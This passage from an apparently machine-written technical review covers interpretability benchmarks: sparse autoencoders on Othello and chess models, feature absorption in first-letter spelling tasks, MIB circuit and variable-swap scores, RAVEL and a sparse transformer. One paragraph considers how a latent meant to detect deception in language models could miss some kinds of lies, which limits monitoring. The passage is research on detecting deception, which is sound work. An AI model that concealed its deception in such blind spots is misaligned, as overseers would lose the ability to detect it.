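The SAEs captured most of the board, but usually not as one latent per square. The exact scores are uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives lower chess scores for piece positions, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference. The Othello coverage score may be too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the benchmark's software adds up scores for 128 properties but divides by 192, because it still counts the empty squares, so a perfect SAE would score only 0.667. If the published 0.52 has this flaw, the true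 average is 0.78, and the gap between the SAEs and the probes shrinks by more than half. The probes' score of 0.99 is above 0.667, so it must have been calculated differently.

Some of the chess properties were poor tests. Coverage for whether the player still has a queen was 0.96 on the trained model and 0.93 on an untrained one, probably because players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on and even an untrained network carries information about the move number. Coverage for whether the player can give check on the next move was 0.54 on the trained model and 0.52 on the untrained one. A latent that fired on every position would also score 0.52 on any property that holds 35% of the time.

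Karvonen and colleagues removed one such shortcut by leaving out pieces that were still on their starting squares. When they included those pieces, an SAE on the first layer of the chess model scored 0.52 on reconstruction, even though that layer contains very little information about the board. The score fell to 0.01 when they left those pieces out.

Other properties may not be in the model at all. Even the linear probes reached an F1 of only 0.68 for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and 0.67 for pins. A low SAE score on these properties may therefore be due more to the chess model than to the SAE.

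### Why SAEs learn combinations

Early attempts to find features for individual squares with SAEs gave mixed results. In 2024, researchers trained an SAE on a weaker Othello model, in which linear probes could detect 180 properties of individual squares. Only 9 of these had a matching latent, although changes to the SAE and the choice of layer later raised the number to 33. He, Ge and colleagues had more success with a smaller model in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained dictionaries on what each attention and MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and report finding every *type* of feature that probes had found. This is a weaker result than finding every square, but it suggests that an SAE's success depends partly on where in the network it is trained.

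Training also favours SAEs that learn combinations, much as it favoured memorising a repeated list in Olah's transcoder, because a few latents for common groups of discs can replace dozens for single squares. Whether this is a failure depends on what the SAE is for. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) rates SAEs above linear probes on Othello-GPT, arguing that probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification while SAEs separate the features that make up the board. But someone who needs to know whether a particular square is occupied would do better with a probe.

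Karvonen and colleagues also used the benchmark to test a new training method, *p-annealing*. A standard SAE is trained with a penalty equal to the sum of its latents' activations, f₁ + f₂ + …, so one latent at strength 4 is penalized as much as four latents at strength 1. Ideally, the penalty would count the active latents, but gradient descent can't minimize a count because small changes in the activations of active latents don't change it. P-annealing replaces the sum with f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … and gradually lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty is 4^0.2 ≈ 1.3 for the single latent and still 4 for the four latents, which is much closer to a count. Training that starts at a low p tends to get stuck in a poor solution, so the method starts at p = 1, where the penalty is easier to optimize. It also adjusts the penalty's overall weight so that its strength doesn't jump as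 p falls.

P-annealing improved coverage over the standard method and roughly matched Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation each time they run. SAEs with 8,192 latents had better board scores than those with 4,096, though the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the SAEs' reconstructions.

### Larger models and broken rules

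Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Prior training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

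Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the activations had cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.97, which they regard as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. This seems too generous, because the method compares models only with one another, not with the board, and models could agree because they all track the move number or the latest move. The versions they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those versions chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time, so their similarity did not reflect reliable knowledge of the rules.

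Cao and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes as the rules require. In each of 1,000 positions, they compared a legal move that flips a particular disc with one that doesn't. A probe's reading of that disc's square changed sharply in the right direction only after the move that flips it. They also had the model play 1,000 games against itself, and 885 contained only legal moves.

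Cao and colleagues then replaced single moves in legal games with illegal ones of three kinds: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and playing where only the opponent could. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94. A second detector, which needs no labelled examples, measures the distance between the activations at successive moves and flags a move if these distances become unusually short afterwards. Its AUC was 0.68, or 0.75 when applied to the latents of a Gated SAE. At the threshold they chose, it would have wrongly flagged 37% of the legal moves. They make no causal claim, and the detector may be responding to unfamiliar input instead of a broken rule, because an illegal move also creates a sequence unlike anything in the training data.

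The choice of training games seems to matter a lot. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, that model could accept a move after one and reject it after the other. Cao and colleagues infer that a model can decode the board and choose legal moves almost perfectly while relying on memorised sequences. However, Li and colleagues' own championship model was well short of perfect. It chose illegal moves 5% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of its squares.

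### One board or many local rules?

Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move, as a person following a list of moves would, because a game can have 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer it in 2024 found many narrow rules instead. For example, one neuron fires if the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the squares B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to other rows. The neuron also fires in some positions where it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the result.

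The model seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and the same researchers found neurons in the middle and later layers that detect about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, using the true board as input. Most of the neurons found for the trapping rule were in layers 5 and 6.

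Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, which would not happen if the model always used the full board to choose its moves. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, and note that an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. But editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model may use both shortcuts and the board, or make a quick guess that later layers refine.

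A model can use local rules and still represent the whole board. Hundreds of neurons could each apply a narrow rule and write to the same "mine" and "yours" directions, from which a probe would recover the board. The probe would correctly show what the model represents but reveal little about how the model computes it, just as finding circles in language models did not settle how they add.

### How far the board is a fair test

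Researchers can know the exact state of the board without knowing how the model encodes it. They know the true directions of planted features, but in Othello-GPT they can compare an SAE's directions only with those a probe has learned. Researchers also choose which properties to score, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects their own knowledge of the games and may leave out concepts the models use. A latent that detects one of the 1,036 patterns behind legal moves could be exactly what the model uses, yet have low coverage for any single square.

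Othello boards are also much denser than the activations SAEs are meant for. Halfway through a game, the 34 discs on the board make 27% of the 128 disc properties true. The artificial activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also have 34 features firing on average, but out of 16,384. Chess is somewhat closer, with at most 32 of 768 piece properties true at once.

Othello-GPT is also unusual in having enough dimensions, 512, to give each of the 128 disc properties its own direction at right angles to the others. The model may represent many other features in the same space, but the discs alone don't require superposition. An SAE that does badly on Othello might therefore do better on language, where most features are probably absent from any given sentence. Success on Othello is also weak evidence that an SAE can find rare features, because nearly every square is filled by the end of a game.

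## Spelling and the letters hidden inside tokens

Spelling offers the same kind of test as the Othello board, but in ordinary language models. A model never receives the letters of a word, but anyone can see them in the text, so researchers can check a method against tens of thousands of known answers. They have used first letters to discover and measure absorption, in which a specific SAE latent fires in place of a general one.

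### What models know about spelling

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. It might merge "s" and "h" into "sh", then "o" and "r" into "or", and eventually join the pieces of "short" into one token. The model receives only the token's number, say 2,805, which doesn't indicate which letters the token contains, and uses it to look up a vector called an embedding.

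Models learn a good deal about spelling anyway. In *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021), a small network learned to spell tokens from their embeddings alone, including some it had not seen in training. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained classifiers to predict from a token's embedding whether it contains a given letter. The classifiers were generally more accurate with embeddings from larger models. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, repeated the test with tokens of matched length. Accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing.

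Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text to find out where this knowledge comes from. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8% when they gave every token a random new spelling, which removed any link between spelling and meaning. When they instead replaced every letter at random each time it appeared, accuracy was still 58.2%, because the tokenizer's merging rules affect which tokens can follow one another.

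The first letter is the easiest for models to get right. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell single tokens of at least five letters. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, but only Llama 3 8B spelled the whole token correctly nearly as often.

### The first-letter task

The standard test comes from *A is for Absorption*, in which David Chanin and colleagues gave models a few worked examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", followed by a new word. For "dog", the model should answer "D". They took residual stream activations at the new word. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, but they also trained SAEs on small Qwen and Llama models.

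Chanin's team trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into a probability. Its weights form a direction, which serves as the reference for a feature such as "starts with S". The team used 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. They then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. For most letters, only one or two latents stood out.

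On average, the chosen latents had the highest F1 in SAEs with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best number of active latents varied by letter, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest number tested.

None of these latents matched the probes, although geometry allows a latent to do so. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else if and only if a flat boundary can. A linear probe uses a flat boundary and does well on first letters, so a latent that did equally well could exist, but training doesn't produce one.

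### The missing word "short"

In one of the SAEs for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with "s" but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

The direction that latent 1085 writes has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so the two add about the same amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

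Chanin's team then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They switched off one latent at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's contribution and repeated the ablation, switching it off made no significant difference, so the model was relying on the latent's S component and not on anything else it contributed about the word "short".

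Exceptions like this one may make it harder to control a model. The team tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and activating the one for another letter. This changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of these failures, though the team didn't test that.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

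The word "short" always starts with "s", so a latent for "short" can carry both facts. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, "short" produces the activation s + w and other S words produce s. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
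| S latent on other S words | 1 | 1 |
| S latent on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" latent on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Direction the "short" latent writes | w | s + w |
| Reconstruction of "short" | s + w | s + w |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption halves the total activation on "short", and the standard sparsity penalty is proportional to that total. There is also a smooth path from one solution to the other. Suppose that the S latent fires at strength 1 − δ on "short" and the "short" latent writes w + δs. The reconstruction is

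(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

for any δ between 0 and 1, while the total activation is 2 − δ. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the penalty by gradually raising δ, without ever making the reconstruction worse.

This proof lets the "short" latent write a vector longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. If the length has to stay at 1, the latent must fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate, so the total falls from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of to 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less. Capping the number of active latents similarly encourages absorption, because it frees a place for another latent.

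Chanin's team confirmed the mechanism by training an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal planted features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one could fire only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Absorption can therefore occur without interference or a shortage of latents, which complicated the larger tests with planted features.

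Absorption can occur even when the link between the two features is imperfect. When the specific feature fired without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on samples containing both, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. The team call this *partial absorption*. Partial absorption also occurred when the general feature varied in strength.

### Scoring absorption

The team's original metric starts with words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter activate. It counts absorption only if one other latent points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and has an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's. This rule misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the letter together. It also fails in later layers because, by about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B,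 attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word itself has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that scores SAEs on eight measures, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works in every layer:

1. Train a probe for each letter, as before.
2. Choose the main latents, starting with the one that best predicts the letter. Add the next best if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, and continue up to a maximum of ten. This avoids penalising harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
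3. Keep the test words whose first letter the probe classifies correctly.
4. For each word, multiply every active latent's strength by the cosine similarity between the direction it writes and the probe's direction. Let M be the total for the main latents and A the total for all other latents with a positive result.
5. If M is smaller than the activation's own component along the probe's direction, the word's score is A/(A + M). Otherwise it is 0.
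6. Average the scores over all the words from step 3.

For example, suppose an activation has a component of 10 along the S direction. The main latents supply 4 of this, other latents supply 5, and the remaining 1 is lost in reconstruction. The word's absorption score is then 5/9, or about 0.56.

The benchmark has three other settings that could exclude weak candidates: a minimum cosine similarity with the probe, a minimum share of the activation's component, and a maximum number of absorbing latents. Their defaults are −1, 0 and the size of the dictionary, so they exclude nothing. A latent that overlaps with the probe's direction by chance therefore counts towards absorption. Such overlaps should raise the scores of SAEs with many active latents, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption in those SAEs. Chance can't explain that trend, although it could still distort comparisons between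 designs with similar scores.

### Designs that absorb less

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and standard ReLU SAEs the most. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of absorption, since Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than p-annealing SAEs but had more absorption.

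Matryoshka's advantage makes sense given its training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. If the S latent is in that part and the "short" latent isn't, that early reconstruction gets worse when the S latent doesn't fire on "short", and this loss offsets the gain in sparsity.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only if its parent does, so a "short" latent placed under an S latent could not replace it completely. Training also requires each level, together with those above it, to reconstruct the activation, and periodically moves latents that never fire to new parents.

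On GPT-2 Small, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption, much less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs had an advantage with small dictionaries, but more of their latents never fired. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but more absorption than TopK, consistent with their poor results on planted features.

A tree of latents can still pair a parent with an unrelated child. Cao and colleagues found a parent latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" that was also weakly active whenever another latent fired on "Republican" or "Democrat". The usual test checks only whether the parent fires whenever the child does, so these two latents pass as a perfect parent-child pair. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents to point towards the child's concept, using a probe as the reference. Some pairs in their tree still fail this stricter test.

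### Families of words

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) describes SASA, a design that arranges latents in groups, with six per group in the main test, and limits the number of active groups instead of the number of active latents. Once a group is active, using another latent inside it doesn't count toward the limit, which removes part of the training pressure toward absorption.

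They also extended the test from letters to ten families of words, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. "Monday" implies "weekday" just as "short" implies "starts with S". These are their results on GPT-2 Small, with the best score among TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for comparison:

| | Best of the other three | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First letters: words with full absorption | 21.4% | 8.7% |
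| Word families: average absorption | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting firing | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The result for word families is less impressive than it looks, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored each SASA group as a single unit but scored the other SAEs' latents one at a time. A group of six latents can hold both "weekday" and "Monday", and the scoring method doesn't count absorption between them. Reducing the groups from six latents to two raised absorption in word families from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's 46.4%. The first-letter result is stronger, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored SASA's latents individually for that task, and the smaller groups raised average absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

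Their comparison also weakens the case for Matryoshka as a general solution. On first letters, BatchTopK was the best of the three rivals, ahead of Matryoshka. The experiments differ in model, layer and number of active latents, so a ranking from one may not hold in another.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study word families too, but they use "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem, in which specific features disappear into a general one. Suppose that k related features are active, each made up of a shared direction plus its own part of length α, and that every active latent costs λ. Using one latent per feature costs λk. Using only the shared direction costs λ for the latent plus α²k in reconstruction error. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

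λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three active features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. With only one active feature, the shared direction never gives a lower loss. A token can't be both "short" and "snake", so this formula doesn't predict what happened to latent 6510. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the relative strength of general and specific directions followed the predicted order across held-out word families. But adding the general direction to the model's activations affected its output no more than adding a specific one, so the experiment doesn't show that the general latent has a special role.

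### From letters to deception

We know the first letter of "short" for certain from the text, but the direction that represents "starts with S" inside the model comes from a probe. SAEBench treats that direction as the ground truth. For "short", ablation showed that the model used the part of the latent along this direction. SAEBench doesn't repeat that check, so its scores measure agreement with the probe.

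A linear probe may also capture only part of the information a model encodes. Hiraoka and Inui couldn't extract letters from embeddings with a linear classifier, but a nonlinear one predicted the first letter with more than 80% accuracy in three of their four models. Linear probes evidently work on first letters in Gemma's residual stream, but a score based on the probe's direction will miss any other spelling information encoded there nonlinearly.

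Safety researchers would like to know whether a latent for deception could have gaps like those of latent 6510. The mechanism suggests that it could. Lying about one's age is always lying, so an SAE with a latent for that kind of lie could reduce activation by silencing its general "lying" latent there. But individual words are likely to get their own latents because they are common and easy to recognise. A rare kind of deception might not get one, and then nothing would absorb the general feature. The results for weekdays and animals don't answer the question, because those families are also lists of words.

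Researchers found the gap at "short" by checking a latent against the vocabulary, but nobody can list every case of deception. They would need to write labelled examples, and would probably miss the same unusual cases as when interpreting the latent. Chanin's team suggest a clue that needs no labels, which is a mismatch between the direction a latent reads and the direction it writes. Absorption causes this mismatch. For example, the "short" latent in the table above responds to w but writes s + w. Such a mismatch can have other causes, so it could tell researchers where to look for missing cases but not confirm that they had found one.

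## Language models in which some internal parts are known

In the spelling tests, researchers know which letter a word begins with but have to infer how a model represents that letter. In other tests on natural language, researchers also make a claim about the model's internals. They either propose an intermediate step that an existing model might carry out and test for it, or build a new model in which they can identify some of the parts.

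### Scoring circuits without an answer key

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) has one track for circuits and another for intermediate variables. Its four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and ARC, a collection of school science questions. Its five models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a small network trained, like those in InterpBench, to contain a known IOI circuit.

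Nobody has an answer key for the circuits in the other four models, so the circuit track measures how much of a model's behaviour a circuit preserves. Every prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. The components in the circuit run normally, while all the others take their activations from the counterfactual. Let m be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual's answer. Then

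faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing).

Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and −4 when every component takes its counterfactual activation. A circuit with m = 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit with m = 12 has a faithfulness of 2, because it favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer.

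The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% to 100% of the network. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. If faithfulness were 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect copy of the model, but CMD would be 0.5.

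EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Exact patching, which measures each edge's effect exactly instead of estimating it from gradients, didn't reliably do better. On IOI, it had the lowest CMD for GPT-2 (0.02) but a high one for Qwen (0.49). In the network with the known circuit, its AUC was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores. The designers ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may partly explain these poor results. Still, the method that best preserved GPT-2's behaviour was the worst at identifying a known circuit for the same task, so high faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit contains the right edges.

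### Later results on circuits

A shared task in 2025 invited researchers to improve on these results. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that combines the edge scores of several methods. Averaged over three model-task pairs, its CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, and both had a CMD of 0.03. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that another entry did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample.

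A CPR of 1.83 and a CMD of 0.03 can't come from the same circuits, because a CPR of 1.83 implies a CMD of at least 0.83. To do well on both, a method has to select, for CPR, the components that help with the task and, for CMD, all the components that affect performance, whether they help or hurt.

In *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry. Their method learns a ranking of components. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, patches the components ranked too low to fit, and adjusts the ranking to increase m. Circuits that behaved exactly like the model would have a CPR of 1, so these circuits must favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does.

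Arora and colleagues recognise this flaw in CPR and also note that large circuits dominate the score. Circuits containing 20% to 100% of the network account for 80% of the range, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 because faithfulness must reach 1 once the circuit includes the whole network. They propose using *compactness* instead, which measures how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, their method either beats an older gradient method or comes close behind it, depending on the type of component, so its advantage is much smaller than the CPR scores suggest.

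*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) addresses the backup problem that made ACDC fail on the OR gate. GPT-2's IOI circuit contains main "name mover" heads, which promote the right name, and backup heads that take over if the main heads stop working. When the researchers patched each group separately, the backups appeared to matter more, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the main heads. When they also held various later components at their normal activations, so that these couldn't compensate for the patch, the main heads had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

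This order agrees with a manual analysis from 2023, although that analysis provides only part of the ground truth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report a better CMD for their circuits than for Arora's published ones, which is unsurprising because Arora's team had trained their ranking to maximize m. More informatively, removing the new circuits reduced performance on the task more than removing Arora's did, even after subtracting the damage to other tasks.

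### Swapping an intermediate variable

The second track of *MIB* tests claims about intermediate steps. For addition, it uses the method taught in schools, in which a carry variable is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25, which equals 42, and 0 in 30 + 47. If we follow the school method on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer becomes 32.

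To test a claim that part of a language model's activation holds the carry, a researcher patches that part from the second sum into the first. The claim passes if the model then answers 32, as the written procedure does. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such pairs on which the model's answer matches the procedure's. InterpBench trains a network to match its procedure under these swaps, whereas MIB checks whether an ordinary model does so without that training.

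No method clearly found the carry. The best result in any layer was 65% for Llama and 44% for Gemma, and the designers consider the Gemma results no better than chance. A patch that did nothing would be right about a quarter of the time, because about a quarter of the pairs require no change.

The models may represent the carry in a form these methods can't detect, or they may not use a carry at all. The second explanation is quite plausible, because Llama 3.1 8B seems to add with circles and Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph showed no sign of carrying. If so, a method that finds no carry is correct but still gets a low score.

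The results were better for multiple-choice questions. The designers proposed that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the right option is fourth in a list labelled A to D, while in the counterfactual it is second in a list labelled Q to T. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should change the answer from D to B, the second letter in the original list. Swapping in the counterfactual's letter should change it to R. With the best method, swapping the position produced the predicted answer 91 to 100% of the time in the best layer of each of the three models tested. It would be hard to get this result from a model with no separate representation of the position.

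### Moving Paris to Japan

MIB's variable track also includes part of *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), an older test by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024). RAVEL covers five kinds of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates. Each of its 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. The aim is to change one attribute inside the model without changing the others.

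For example, a researcher might propose a set of directions that represents a city's country. The test takes the activation at the last token of "Paris" and replaces its component along those directions with the one from "Tokyo". These are the answers that count as correct:

| Prompt | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe |
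| People in Paris speak | French | French |

The *Cause* score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute where the answer changes as intended. The *Iso* score is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same. The overall score is the average of the two. Leaving the model unchanged would give an Iso score of 100% and an overall score of about 50%.

By that standard, the original results on Llama 2 7B were modest. On entities held out from training, across the whole benchmark, SAE latents scored 48.6%, a selection of raw neurons 52.2%, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS) 56.5%. DAS uses labelled examples to learn directions that have the intended effect when swapped. A version of DAS that was also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged scored 60.1%. RAVEL scores are noisy, so small differences between methods mean little.

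The table describes an impossible city that is in both Japan and Europe. If a model works out the continent from the country, changing the country will also change the continent, even if the method has located the country perfectly. Huang and colleagues note that a country determines its continent and that some attributes may be inseparable. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, while language and continent were easier to separate. This agreement suggests that the difficulty comes from the model. But all five methods look for neurons or linear directions, so the difficulty could also come from a limitation they share.

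Researchers can look up the facts about cities, but it is a hypothesis that a model stores each fact separately, or that it computes a carry when it adds. A swap that works reliably on new examples supports both the hypothesis and the method, but if it fails, researchers have to find out which of them is wrong.

### SAE latents against raw neurons

These percentages are the best results in any layer for Llama 3.1 8B. "Neurons" are single coordinates of an activation. For the middle three rows, the researchers used labelled examples to learn which units to swap.

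| | Carry | Position of answer | Position of answer (ARC) | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 65 | 91 | 84 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 58 | 73 | 82 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Principal components | 56 | 74 | 83 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| SAE latents | 55 | 65 | 67 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 45 | 68 | 72 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE latents did worse than raw neurons in every column, and for answer position they also did worse than swapping the entire activation. On Gemma, SAEs were one point ahead of neurons for continent and language, but well behind for country and both kinds of answer position. DAS's lead is less surprising, because it learns its directions from labelled examples of the target variable. It is a useful upper reference for methods without labels, but someone who doesn't know which variable to look for can't use it.

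*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) did better without labels by dropping the assumption that features are single directions. Its method divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it. As with SAEs, labelled examples are used only to choose which units to swap. The method beat SAEs in all eight comparisons and narrowly beat DAS on continent. Part of its lead over the SAEs may come from being trained on the benchmark's own examples, since the SAEs were general-purpose.

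On Gemma, swapping only the centres of regions worked as well as the full method for continents, countries and languages, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 80% to 39%. A city's continent may therefore depend on roughly where its activation lies, and the position of an answer on finer variation within a region.

In the shared task, one team replaced the linear directions of DAS with nonlinear functions. On Llama, this raised the best score for country from 64% to 79% and for language from 70% to 79%. Arad and colleagues warn that functions that are flexible enough can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. A simpler variant did about as well on cities but no better than DAS on the carry, which is mildly reassuring. The team didn't report a carry result for the most flexible version, which has the highest risk of finding variables the model lacks.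 Testing that version on a variable known to be absent from the model would show how much of the gain is real.

### A language model with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) presents a language model built to contain units that an interpretability method should recover. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on TinyStories, short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active keep their activations at each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight vectors that anyone can read from the weights. Planted-feature activations are also sums of a few known vectors, but this model learned its vectors from text.

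A test of whether the neurons have clear meanings used GPT-4o-mini to describe each neuron from the passages on which it fired most strongly. Using only this description, GPT-4o-mini then predicted whether the neuron would fire on each of 20 other passages, half of which activated it. Its accuracy over 100 neurons was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was 0.667 for a dense model with equally wide layers, so the limit of eight active neurons made much more difference than the width. The test favoured passages on which neurons fired strongly, so it is less informative about weak firing.

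We know exactly which neurons fired and what each one added to the residual stream, but we infer each neuron's meaning, such as "loud sounds" or "the moral at the end of a story", from examples. A neuron may also be the wrong unit for some concepts. If the model spreads a concept over several neurons, a method that recovers the concept as one direction will score lower.

Korznikov and colleagues used the known vectors to compare an SAE with a transcoder on the third of the five layers. Both had to reproduce the MLP's output using 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same numbers as in the real layer. On average, the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest latent was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The closest of 8,192 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder still scored higher when they changed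 the number of active latents or used BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs.

The SAE did poorly even though the layer satisfies its assumptions exactly and the true vectors would have been a perfect dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also led by Korznikov, found the same kind of failure with random planted directions. The researchers suggest that a transcoder is less free to learn convenient but wrong directions because it must reproduce what the layer does with each input.

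The transcoder also had an advantage it wouldn't have on most language models, because the layer it was copying, unlike an ordinary MLP, is itself a wide, sparse network of almost the same design. Even with this advantage, the typical match was loose, since a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

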